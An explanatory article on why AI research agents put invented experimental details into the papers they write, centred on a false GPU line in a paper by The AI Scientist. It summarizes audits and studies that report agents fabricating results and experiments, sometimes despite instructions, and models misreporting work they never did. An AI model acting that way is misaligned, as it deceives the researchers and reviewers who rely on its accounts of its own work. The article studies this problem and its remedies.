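# Invented Experimental Details in AI-Written Scientific Papers

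## What papers say about their experiments, and how one AI-written paper got it wrong

An AI research agent is a language model and supporting software that together plan experiments, write and run code, and draft a scientific paper about the results. These papers sometimes contain invented details, which are statements about how an experiment was run that the model wrote without any source. Typical examples are the name of a graphics processor (GPU), the version of a software library, and the value of a training setting.

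An experimental detail is any fact about how an experiment was run, as opposed to what it found. In machine learning, these details include the hardware, software versions, data handling, procedure and settings. A setting is a value someone chooses before or during a run, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model), the batch size (how many examples each step uses), the number of random seeds (starting values for the random number generator) or the numerical precision.

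Researchers publish these facts so that others can repeat the work. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) call a study reproducible when independent investigators can reach its conclusions by following the documentation the original team shared. They used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, from 2014 to 2024, for seven items: open code, open datasets, the split between training and test data, pseudocode, hardware, software dependencies and experimental setup. The share of empirical papers with at least five of these items rose from 8% to 43%. Between 2019, when the NeurIPS conference introduced the first reproducibility checklist, and 2024, hardware descriptions spread faster than any other item, by about 7.6 percentage points a year.

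If a paper omits the setup, a team repeating the experiment must search for workable settings again, which takes time and computing power. If it omits the hardware and software, the team may use different ones, and the difference can shift results enough to change a conclusion, especially when one method beats another by a small margin. Coakley and colleagues count only whether a paper contains an item, so a false GPU name scores as well as a true one. For someone trying to repeat the work, a false name is arguably worse than a missing one, because they would at least know to ask the authors for a missing name.

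### From idea to manuscript

The best-known agent of this kind is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agent turns a small working program into a paper for less than $15.

1. People supply the program, known as the template, which trains a simple model.
2. A language model proposes research ideas, scores them, and drops those that look too similar to papers in the Semantic Scholar database.
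3. A coding assistant named Aider, which runs on the same kind of language model, edits the template and runs up to five experiments. When the program crashes, the error message goes back to Aider for up to four attempts at a repair.
4. After each experiment Aider receives the results and adds notes to a text file, in the style of a laboratory journal. At the end it edits a plotting script and describes each figure in the notes.
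5. Aider then fills in a blank conference paper section by section. Its material is the notes and the plots, and its instructions are to use only real results and real citations.
6. A separate reviewer, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the text of the finished PDF, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection.

The agent's working files are everything it leaves besides the paper: code, configuration, logs and result files. The writing step can draw on much of this material, since Aider also has access to its own history of work on the code, but it has no access to information about the machine. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the system, includes the full template for one of the three research areas in its supplement. At the end of a run, the template script saves four summary numbers per dataset: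 training time, a loss, sample generation time, and a measure of sample quality. It checks whether a GPU is available but does not record which GPU it is or which library versions are installed.

The newer version of the system has a similar gap. Its agent writes the program from scratch and tries many variants, and a language model condenses the experimental journal before passing it to the writing model. The journal has fields for code, results, error messages, comments on figures and evaluations of each attempt, but none for hardware. The prompt does require every program to print the device it runs on, but the output is only "cuda" or "cpu", which doesn't identify the GPU model. The missing facts could be supplied by a run record, a structured file that a program writes during the experiment and that lists the machine, software and settings.

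### The V100 that was an H100

Lu and colleagues chose one paper to examine closely, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which their system produced with the model Claude Sonnet 3.5. It concerns diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The idea was to split the noise-removing network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail, and let it learn how much weight to give each. The tests used four sets of points in the plane, arranged as a circle, a dinosaur, a line and a pair of crescents named "moons".

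At the end of the section on experimental setup, the model wrote that all experiments used "PyTorch 1.9 on a single NVIDIA V100 GPU with a fixed random seed", and added that the implementation was publicly available. The GPUs were actually H100s. Lu and colleagues list the sentence under "hallucination", the usual word for fluent but false statements by language models. They point out that the agent could not have known the hardware, and that it guessed the version of PyTorch, the library that ran the training, without checking. They do not give the actual version.

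The same paper reported its main results accurately. Lu and colleagues compared the numbers in its main results table with the experimental logs and found that they matched exactly, with every long decimal correctly rounded. The headline figure was also correct. On the dinosaur data, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the generated points stray from the real ones, fell by 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. But a correct results table is no evidence that the hardware line is correct, because the notes contained a source for the table and none for the hardware. The model wrote a hardware line anyway because of how language models learn to write.

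The automated review that Lu and colleagues printed with the paper gave it an overall score of 5 and recommended rejection. It criticized the thin theory, high computing requirements, narrow choice of datasets, lack of further comparisons, and unclear explanation of an "autoencoder aggregator", a component that appears nowhere in the paper. It did not question the GPU, the PyTorch version or the seed. This was a manuscript-only review, in which the reviewer (a person or a model) sees only the paper, and the paper contained nothing to check the hardware line against.

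A review with working files, in which the reviewer can also read the code, logs and results, would have revealed more. A claim is traceable when the working files contain a source that describes the same thing. If the files from this run, like the template, contained no information about the machine, a careful reviewer could have established that "V100" was untraceable, but would have had to ask the people who ran the machine to learn that it was false.

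Two years later, Yamada and colleagues reprinted the case in almost the same words but softened the heading from "Hallucination of Experimental Details" to "Hallucination of Minor Experimental Details". According to the 2024 account, the system "frequently" made up facts that nobody had given it, such as the hardware, while the 2026 account says it "occasionally" makes up whole results or experimental details. Neither publication gives a count, so the change of adverb is weak evidence of improvement. An early prompt also demanded ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time), and when no such experiments existed, the model sometimes invented the whole table. Explicit instructions reduced that problem, but Yamada and colleagues report that the system still makes up details like the hardware. The journal version, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu,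 Lu and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*), gives inaccurate citations as its example of hallucination in the limitations section and leaves the full list of failures to the supplement.

### Where to look up a detail

Whether anyone can check an experimental detail depends on where the truth about it lies. The denoising paper has an example of each case.

| Where the truth lies | What belongs there | Example from the denoising paper |
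|---|---|---|
| The machine | GPU model and number, memory | V100, where the true answer was H100 |
| The installed software | Versions of libraries and drivers | PyTorch 1.9, a guess |
| The resolved configuration | Learning rate, batch size, number of steps | Batch size 256 and 100 noise steps, both as in the template |
| The code | Optimizer, data handling, structure of the model | Adam, where the template has AdamW |
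| Nowhere in the files | Reasons for a choice, tuning by hand, future plans | Settings "not extensively tuned" |

Details about the machine are the easiest to lose. Once the job ends and someone else is using the GPU, they can be recovered only if a person or a program recorded them. Software versions can be looked up for a little longer, until the next update. The code doesn't show them, because a line that loads PyTorch works without naming a version.

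The resolved configuration is the set of values a run used, once the program had combined its defaults with any configuration file and command-line options. These values can differ from what a quick look at the code suggests. In the diffusion template, for example, the noise scheduler defaults to 1,000 steps, but the main script passes it 100. The paper correctly reports 100. A writer who had read only the scheduler's code would have wrongly reported 1,000, and could have cited a line of code as support.

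Claims about the code have to be checked against the version that ran. The paper names the optimizer Adam, while the template contains AdamW, a variant that handles one form of regularization differently. This looks like an error, but the agent edited its copy of the script during the run, so only that copy can show whether the paper is wrong. Some facts about data handling are found only when somebody reads the code suspecting a problem. Another paper by the system scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. When Yamada and colleagues examined its code, they found that about 57% of the test set also occurred in the training set, because the program drew both at random and never checked for duplicates.

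The remaining details don't appear in the files at all. The denoising paper says that its settings were not extensively tuned. Lu and colleagues mention that they did some minor tuning when they prepared the template, which is consistent with the remark, but the script contains no trace of that tuning. An auditor can't confirm such a statement from the files and would have to ask an author.

### False, lucky, misplaced or mistaken

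A detail is invented if it has no source, even if it happens to be true. "V100" was invented and false. The sentence about public code was probably invented too, although it turned out to be true. Lu and colleagues did put the code online, but presumably after the model had written its draft, and nothing in their description suggests that anyone had told the model about the plan. A fact-checker would pass that sentence, but it has the same problem as "V100" because the model produced both in the same way, and the next guess may be false.

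Misattribution is a different fault, in which a paper reports a real value from the agent's files for the wrong experiment, metric or run. The denoising paper has no clear instance, but its results table can be used to construct one. Training on the dinosaur data took 36.68 seconds for the original model and 73.94 seconds for the final one. If the paper had given 36.68 seconds for the final model, a hasty checker would have found that number in the logs and accepted the claim. A claim is traceable only if its source is about the same experiment, metric and run.

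Authors make an honest mistake when they work from the right source but misreport it, as humans often do. According to the denoising paper, the fine-detail branch receives an enlarged version of each point, with four numbers instead of two. The code in the 2024 publication computes four numbers but passes only the first two to the branch. The model had that code and described what it was meant to do. Oddly, Yamada and colleagues print a different excerpt for the same paper, in which the enlarged version has 256 numbers and all of them reach the branch. Only the 2024 excerpt fits the paper's equations and the error that both publications describe, which is a good reason to check a paper against the archived files.

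Researchers who audit AI-written papers often also use the word "fabrication" for a claim that contradicts the code, logs or results, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. This groups claims differently from the distinctions above. An honest mistake about the code counts as a fabrication, but an invented GPU name does not if no file records which GPU was used, because the name then contradicts nothing.

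### When a wrong detail does harm

Claims about time and cost depend on the hardware. Suppose a paper reports that training took 100 hours on a V100, but it actually ran on a much faster H100. A laboratory that books 100 hours on a V100 will run out of time before its model is ready, and anyone who compares the figure with other V100 results will credit the method with speed that came from the chip. The error matters less in the denoising paper. Its main point about time is that the new model takes about twice as long to train as the old one, which is still true if both ran on the same kind of machine. The absolute times may also be about right, since Lu and colleagues note that experiments this small would probably take about as long on cheaper GPUs.

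Results can also depend on the environment, which is a problem when improvements are small. On the line data, the new model improved the KL divergence from 0.161 to 0.153. If a change of GPU or PyTorch version moved the measurement by 0.01, that improvement could vanish. Someone checking the result would use PyTorch 1.9 on a V100, the environment reported in the paper. If they got a different result, they couldn't tell whether the method had failed or the original experiment had run in a different environment.

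The claim of a fixed seed may be the most consequential part of the sentence, because a reader who trusts it has less reason to check whether chance explains the results. The template's main script sets no seed, although the agent may have added one. In the results table, the run named "Adaptive Weighting" reached 0.871 on the dinosaur data, and the run named "Weight Analysis" reached 1.034. The paper describes the second run as a study of the same model's weights, with no change to its design. If that is right, a fixed seed should normally have given nearly equal numbers. The gap of 0.163 is also larger than the paper's headline improvement of 0.127, so chance alone might account for that improvement.

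By comparison, correcting "V100" to "H100" would leave every reported KL value, and the argument built on them, unchanged, so "minor" is a fair description of the error's effect on the findings. But the error reduces the reader's trust in the statements around it. One short sentence gives a false GPU, a guessed version number and a seed that may not have existed, all as confidently as the paper gives the correct batch size a few lines earlier. Lu and colleagues themselves advise against taking the scientific content of these papers at face value, and suggest treating them as hints of ideas worth following up.

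## Why language models fill in details they do not know

The model that wrote the false V100 line was never given the GPU's real name. Papers customarily name the GPU, and in the model's training text that name was often "V100". Training had also given the model little reason to leave the detail out. Reviewers' requests for more detail and requests to describe work the model never did played no visible part in this case, but they lead to worse inventions elsewhere.

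### The fact never reaches the writing model

A language model writes from patterns it learned in training and from its context, which is the instructions, notes and files it receives for the task. If it is writing up an experiment that ran last night, it can't have learned in training which GPU was used, because training had already ended. If the context doesn't name the GPU either, the model can only guess the name or leave it out.

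Research agents lose facts like this because they split the work between programs. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the University of Tokyo that starts from one published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper about the result. Its coding assistant, Anthropic's Claude Code, can read, search and write files but isn't allowed to run anything. A separate script runs each program and passes back the output and error messages. So the model that writes the code can't look up details of the machine running it unless one of its programs happens to print them.

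For the write-up, the model receives a conference template, a file of instructions, the original paper's source text and code, the code of the new method, and summaries of the experiments with their results and figures. None of these is specifically about the machine that ran the experiments. The original paper's source text may even be worse than no information, because if it lists a GPU, the model could copy that name into a paper about different runs on a different machine, and the error would look well sourced.

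Sometimes the correct detail is in the model's files but doesn't reach the paper. Miyai and colleagues supplied the results of ablation studies as data files, and found that the model made far fewer copying errors when a program also converted them into finished tables. One of the agent's papers describes a processing step that was optional in the code and never used in the experiments. Miyai and colleagues attribute this error to the many edits the coding assistant makes while searching for an improvement, since each edit makes the code harder to describe.

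The reasons for a result are the hardest details to supply because often nobody knows them. Jr. AI Scientist changes its code until it scores higher than the original method, but no step tests why a change helped. The papers it writes still explain the improvement, and Miyai and colleagues call these explanations plausible but groundless.

### The genre expects an answer

Conferences have spent years persuading authors to include experimental details in their papers, and a model that learns from those papers also learns which details to include. When the model doesn't know a detail, it may therefore invent one, although leaving it out would do little harm.

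NeurIPS introduced its checklist because machine learning papers kept leaving gaps in their descriptions of methods. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 34% of reviewers found the authors' checklist answers useful for judging a submission, and that papers with useful answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful authors write both better papers and better checklists. Either way, an author who wants a paper accepted has a reason to fill in every line of the checklist.

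Hardware reporting changed most clearly. Coakley and colleagues fitted trend lines to the years before and after each conference introduced its checklist. At NeurIPS, the share of papers that describe their hardware rose by 0.81 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.74 points a year from 2019 to 2024. The later rate adds up to about 59 points over five years, so a clear majority of NeurIPS papers presumably described their hardware by 2024. The share that report software versions did not grow before 2019 and rose by only 1.64 points a year afterwards.

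The overall levels are lower. Coakley and colleagues labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand to test their method, and the accuracy figures from that test imply that 55 of them (34%) described hardware and 14 (9%) gave software versions. The sample covers 2014 to 2024, so it understates recent practice for hardware. To count as giving software versions, a paper normally had to list them for several components, so "PyTorch 1.9" alone might not have qualified.

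It is less clear that the checklists caused the change. Coakley and colleagues compared seven items at five conferences and found faster growth after the checklist in 15 of the 35 cases, which is no better than chance (p = 0.84). Hardware was the only item whose reporting grew faster at all five, but one of them, ICLR, has only an optional guideline that doesn't mention hardware. Authors also choose where to submit, and those who dislike checklists may go elsewhere. ICML's apparent jump in growth, from 1.56 to 7.35 points a year, is based on two years of data. The cause hardly matters for a language model, because the papers in its training text include a hardware line more and more often either way.

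### The most common value fills the gap

A model includes a hardware line because the genre calls for one. It fills that line with a particular false name because of pretraining, the first stage of training, which adjusts the model's parameters until the text it generates resembles a huge collection of existing text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this process leads to false statements even when the training text contains none. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then they set up a sorting test, in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The two error rates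 are linked:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from actual frequencies at that threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. That leaves the sorting error, so a model must sometimes write falsehoods about any subject where it cannot tell true statements from false ones.

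Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) made an earlier version of the argument and derived a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2025 paper extends the bound to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know".

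The GPU used in a new experiment is a more extreme case, since that fact is absent from the training text. But it is easier to guess than a birthday, because only a handful of GPU models are common in research, while a birthday has 364 wrong answers. Having fewer wrong answers makes |V|/|E| larger and the bound weaker.

Suppose, for illustration, that 45% of the papers in the training text that name a GPU name a V100, and the rest name three other GPUs, with shares of 25%, 20% and 10%. If the laboratory's GPU follows the same distribution, a language model that always writes "V100" will be right 45% of the time. A language model that picks names in proportion to their shares will be right 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10² of the time, or about 32%. Now suppose that laboratories have since bought new equipment and only 10% still use V100s. The language model that always writes "V100" will then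 be right 10% of the time, and its training text contains no evidence of the drop.

One would expect such a lag in practice, because training text stops at some date and the papers in it describe machines that their authors had already been using for a while. The denoising paper fits this expectation, though one case can't establish a pattern. It reported a V100, which came out in 2017, and PyTorch 1.9, which came out in 2021, but the experiments ran on H100s, which came out in 2022. The instructions that Coakley and colleagues wrote for the language model that read the papers provide a small further hint. Their example of a proper hardware description listed three GPUs, including the "Tesla V100", and their example of a proper software description was "Python 3.8, PyTorch 1.9, and CUDA 11.1". They only wanted typical examples, and they chose both of the values that The AI Scientist invented.

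Pretraining also affects how often a model leaves a detail out. In the formal model of Kalai and colleagues, the training text answers each question with probability α and otherwise contains "I don't know". Researchers hardly ever write that they don't know which GPU they used; they either name it or leave it out. If an omission counts as a kind of "I don't know", the rise in hardware reporting is a rise in α, and a model that imitates recent papers will leave out the GPU less often than one that imitates papers from 2014.

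### Grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further with feedback, partly to make it more truthful. Models still guess after this stage, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how the field grades them. Most tests of language models work like a multiple-choice exam in which a blank answer gets zero points and a guess might get one. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some false statements.

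Under this grading, a guess that has any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. Developers who select models by their test scores will therefore tend to select models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

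p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

Suppose a model's guess about the GPU has a 45% chance of being right. With no penalty for wrong answers, the guess scores 0.45 points on average. With t = 0.75, it scores 0.45 − 0.55 × 3 = −1.2 points on average, so the model does better by admitting that it doesn't know. The table gives the expected score for this guess and for some that are more likely to be right.

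| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.45 | −0.10 | −1.20 | −4.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The more details a methods section contains, the more likely a model is to guess at least one wrong. If a model guesses five independent details with a 60% chance of getting each one right, it will get three right on average, but all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). To have a 75% chance of getting all five right, it would need about a 94% chance on each. Real details aren't quite independent, since a model that guesses the right GPU has probably also guessed software from the right period. The true figure would therefore be somewhat higher than 8%, but still low for a paragraph that presents every detail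 as fact.

Giving the agent a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing, and a search through the working files will find nothing about the GPU if no program recorded it.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how much of a given model's guessing comes from benchmarks. It also fits exam questions, which require an answer, better than papers. A model writing a methods section can leave out a detail it doesn't know, such as the hardware used, and readers may not notice. It no longer has that option once a reviewer asks for the missing detail.

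### Requests for more detail lead to more invention

Jr. AI Scientist revises each draft three times, each time using comments from AI reviewers that run on GPT-4o and follow the official NeurIPS review form. A typical comment is that "important parameter details are missing". This is useful to a human author, who can look up the parameters, but a writing model that can't find them has to leave the criticism unanswered or make up values.

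Miyai and colleagues found that such comments often led to fabrication. When a reviewer complained that the paper lacked thorough ablation studies, the writing model often added studies that nobody had run, and the review score went up. The report's examples are invented experiments, but a request for a missing parameter puts the model in the same position.

Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They explicitly told the model not to invent data or results when a comment asked for an experiment or comparison it did not have, and they gave it fuller, easy-to-read summaries of the real experiments, with the settings and outcome of each. The summaries mattered more. Even when told not to, the model tended to fabricate unless it also had enough correct information. This is decent evidence that missing facts are a cause of fabrication, because supplying them changed the model's behavior, although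 they don't report how often it fabricated under each condition.

The two remedies together did not solve the problem. For each of three original papers, the agent produced six new ones, and an author who knew the field picked the best. Miyai and colleagues then checked the three chosen papers against the code and results. At least two described additional experiments that had never taken place, although the instructions forbade inventing them. The invented experiments tended to appear in the ablation and analysis passages rather than in the main results, where a reader would notice them more easily.

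Selecting papers by review score seems to make fabrication worse. In one group of six, the automated reviewer DeepReviewer gave the chosen paper a 6 and others 6.25 and 6.50. When Miyai and colleagues read the higher-scoring papers, they found more false numbers and claims than in the chosen one. A developer who kept the top-scoring paper would have kept one with more fabrication. This is similar to the exam problem, but the grader here is a reviewer that sees only the manuscript.

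The evidence comes from one system, built on one family of models (the coding assistant ran Claude Sonnet 4), and its developers did the checking. However, they knew the code well and had little reason to exaggerate the system's faults.

### Accounts of work that never happened

The papers discussed so far were based on real experiments, even if some parts were invented. Models also describe actions they never took. In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had named a MacBook Pro, macOS and a Python version as the setup for code it had never run.

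The program was never run, so there was no true value for the model to get wrong. But people have written many descriptions of running code, often on a laptop, and a model that imitates them will also mention a laptop and its operating system. These details make the account more convincing because readers tend to assume that a writer who can name the Python version saw the program run.

Scientific papers are full of phrases such as "we ran", "we tuned" and "we verified". These are claims about what the authors did, but an AI research agent's writing model may have done none of it. In Jr. AI Scientist, one component edits the code and another runs it. The writing model receives files about this work and describes it in the first person plural. If the files don't mention a tuning step or a check, the model can still report one because such phrases are common in papers. The denoising paper's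 remark that its settings were "not extensively tuned" may have arisen this way, even though it was roughly true.

Halstead and Westover studied a similar behavior in o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They gave it tasks beyond its abilities, such as working out the output of some code by following the algorithm exactly as written. Language models sometimes claim to have finished such tasks when they haven't. Because o3-mini writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, they could compare its reasoning with its claims, and they concluded that o3-mini often deceived intentionally when given certain difficult requests. They suggest that this deception could be a predictable result of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules, but they also propose other explanations and experiments to decide between them.

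### Gap-filling or deception

One explanation for invented details is gap-filling, in which the model lacks the fact and writes whatever usually appears in its place. The other is deception, in which the model has the truth, or a usable sign that the fact is missing, and writes something false to satisfy the reader. Some cases fall between the two. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff by giving specific answers they have little confidence in. They cite research that found signals of uncertainty, both inside models and in their answers to direct questions, that help predict whether a statement is correct. So a model may contain a sign that "V100" is only a guess even though the sentence it writes shows no doubt.

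Gap-filling is the simpler explanation for the GPU line. As far as anyone can tell, the context contained no true value for the model to hide. The false value was typical of published papers and did not strengthen the paper's main claim.

The invented ablation studies are harder to explain as gap-filling. The writing model had summaries of the real experiments, an instruction not to invent others, and a complaint that only a new experiment could address. Its inventions also made the paper look better. This suggests a bluff, or something worse. But fuller information helped more than the instruction did, as one would expect if the model was mainly filling gaps. The report doesn't contain enough evidence to show which explanation is right, and both may be true of different passages in the same paper.

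The most direct test would be to give the model the missing fact. If the context clearly states that the run used an H100 and the paper then names an H100, the model probably made the earlier error because it didn't know which GPU was used. If the paper still gets stated facts wrong, mainly where the truth is embarrassing, missing information no longer explains the errors. An experimenter should choose details that matter to the paper's success, such as the number of seeds, because a model has little to gain from lying about a GPU.

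Repeating the request would also help show whether a model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Varying answers suggest guessing, since a model hiding a known date could give the same false date each time. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence against guessing, because a model can make the same common guess every time.

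Another approach is to ask the same question with and without pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy because many supposed honesty tests only measure whether a model's beliefs are correct. Among the models tested, larger ones were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. A similar test for papers would ask the writing model, in a neutral setting, which GPU ran the experiments. If it replies that it has no information but names a V100 when completing a methods section, the paper expresses a certainty that the model doesn't show elsewhere. A capable model might well do this, so better general knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model won't invent details.

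A model's written reasoning can supply stronger evidence, as in the o3-mini case. If the model wrote that it lacked a fact and then planned to make one up, the invented detail would be hard to explain as an innocent mistake. The absence of such a passage would show much less, since a model can guess without saying so.

Researchers could also try to make the model more honest and see whether the inventions stop. Anthropic has tested ways to do this on models that state things they believe to be false. The best were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception. If one of these methods removed the false GPU names, the model probably had some sign that it was guessing. But the same training might just make a model more cautious about everything, including details it has right.

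What a laboratory should do depends on why models invent details. If they are mostly filling gaps, giving them a run record will prevent many of the inventions. But if they sometimes deceive, a model could have the complete record and still write something else, so somebody would have to compare the finished paper with the files.

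## How often AI-written papers misstate the work, and why reviewers miss it

Several teams have compared AI-written papers with the working files behind them. Most found that a large share of the papers misstate the work. The rates ranged from 5% of papers for one agent to 100% for several others, partly because the agents differ and partly because the teams differed in what they counted and how strictly. None of the teams counted invented hardware names or software versions separately.

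### Two small studies from 2025

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave the first version of The AI Scientist a simple movie recommendation program and asked it for ways to make the program use less energy. Five of the twelve experiments failed because the agent couldn't repair its own code. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which (57%) contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. Some were performance figures and others were settings, but Beel and colleagues don't count the settings separately. In one experiment, the agent's program was supposed to compare four values of a setting, from 2 to 5, but it used 2 every time.

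Seven manuscripts from one program, one small dataset and one language model (GPT-4o) are too few to establish a rate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 90%.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 80%. The benchmark contains 201 research tasks based on workshops at machine learning conferences, but the 80% refers to only ten of them. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for these ten tasks and reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data for eight. The confidence interval is again wide, from about 44% to 97%. The execution logs suggest that when a program crashes or a software package is missing, the agent generates plausible results instead of reporting the failure. It did this even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabrication.

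The 80% measures how often results were invented, so it doesn't show how often a paper on a real experiment gets the settings wrong. A second analysis by Chen and colleagues comes closer to measuring that. They checked papers by their own agent and by the second version of The AI Scientist for four kinds of error: faked results, hallucinated methodology, incorrect citations and mathematical errors. "Hallucinated methodology" means the paper describes a technique the code doesn't implement, such as reinforcement learning when the program does none. For both agents, hallucinated methodology and faked results each appeared in more than half of the ten tasks, and nearly all the papers by The AI Scientist had both.

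In that analysis, two language models flagged errors and human annotators then checked the flagged evidence, so the annotators never saw errors that both models missed. A false GPU name would also have had no obvious category.

### Three larger audits from 2026

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called ResearchArena, in which coding agents do research with little guidance. Claude Code (with the model Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. Two members of the team then compared every paper with its working files.

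In this audit, a result mismatch was a number in the paper that differed from the result files or logs. A setting mismatch was a setting in the text that differed from the configuration, or a component described in the paper that the code lacked. Counting setting mismatches is the closest any of these audits comes to counting false experimental details, but the headline rates combine both kinds of mismatch. Those rates are 5% of papers for Codex (2 of 39), 31% for Claude Code (12 of 39) and 77% for Kimi Code (30 of 39). With only 39 papers, Codex's underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 17%.

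The mismatches vary in seriousness. A compiler paper by Claude Code reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. For an image recognition paper, Kimi Code typed the desired scores into its program, which then added random variation to imitate separate runs.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of coding agent and language model on 100 tasks from seven scientific fields, for a total of 800 runs. In 72.1% of the runs, the code differed from the method that the agent described. In 60.5%, the write-up contained a claim that nobody could trace to the code or logs. One of these write-ups reported that pruning half of a neural network's connections reduced its energy use to about 596 picojoules, but the result file listed 1,191.4 picojoules for both the pruned and the unpruned network. The model had apparently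 halved the number because it assumed that half the connections would use half the energy.

A language model with access to all the files labelled the runs. Human experts also labelled 50 of them and agreed with 85% of the failures the model found, while the model found 81% of the failures the experts found. Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each type of failure, so the 72.1% and 60.5% figures are approximate.

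Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, applied the strictest test. They asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Each of nine agents then wrote one paper on each of the 15 proposals. Every proposal had a list of integrity questions, such as whether the paper's numbers could be traced to the logs. The agents knew the requirements in advance, had no time limit, and could return to their work up to five times. A paper had to pass every question, and 114 of the 135 papers (84%) failed at least one.

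Among the failures, 90 papers differed from their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 described work the agent had never done. Many had more than one of these faults. Some also failed for misconduct other than false statements, such as using held-out test data during development.

| Audit | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | 7 papers, one agent | Wrong or hallucinated numbers, some of them settings | 57% |
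| Chen and colleagues | 10 tasks, one agent | Results based on synthetic or placeholder data | 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 117 papers, three agents | Results or settings that differ from the working files | 5%, 31% and 77% by agent |
| Fei and colleagues | 800 runs, eight systems | Code that differs from the described method | 72.1% |
| Fei and colleagues | The same 800 runs | Claims without a trace in the code or logs | 60.5% |
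| Lee and colleagues | 135 papers, nine agents | At least one failed integrity question | 84% |

The rates show that these agents often misstate their work, but not how much more often than people do, because none of the five teams audited human-written papers in the same way.

### The missing count of hardware and version claims

No published study appears to measure how often AI-written papers name the wrong GPU or software version. The audits above couldn't have measured this reliably, because they compare papers with working files, which may not record the GPU.

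The closest study concerns papers written by people. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports a survey that asked authors what hardware they had used for 312 papers. Their answers gave a GPU type for 292 papers, but 48.3% of those papers didn't include it in the text. This measures omission. The same survey could presumably show how often the GPU named in a paper differs from the one its authors remember using, but the published comparison doesn't include that.

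The study also seems to make a small labeling error. It gives 141 as the number of papers that name a GPU type, but 141 is 48.3% of 292, so it is probably the number that don't. The counts for the number of GPUs and GPU hours have the same problem.

A proper count for AI-written papers would need several steps.

1. A program records the GPU, the library versions and the settings during each run, and stores them where the writing model can't read them.
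2. Readers list every specific hardware and version claim in the finished papers. The rules of Coakley and colleagues would serve for this, since they exclude vague phrases such as "on a GPU" and software names without version numbers.
3. The readers compare each claim with the record. For correct claims, they also check whether the model had a source, because a lucky guess is still an invented detail.
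4. They report false claims as a share of all claims and as a share of all papers. An agent that never mentions its GPU would otherwise look perfectly accurate.
5. They repeat the test with the record in the model's context, to see how many errors remain when the model has the facts.

The sample would have to be fairly large. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers on natural language processing, of which 49.6% name a GPU model. If AI-written papers do so equally often, about 58 out of 117 would name one. If 20% of those names were false, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 30%.

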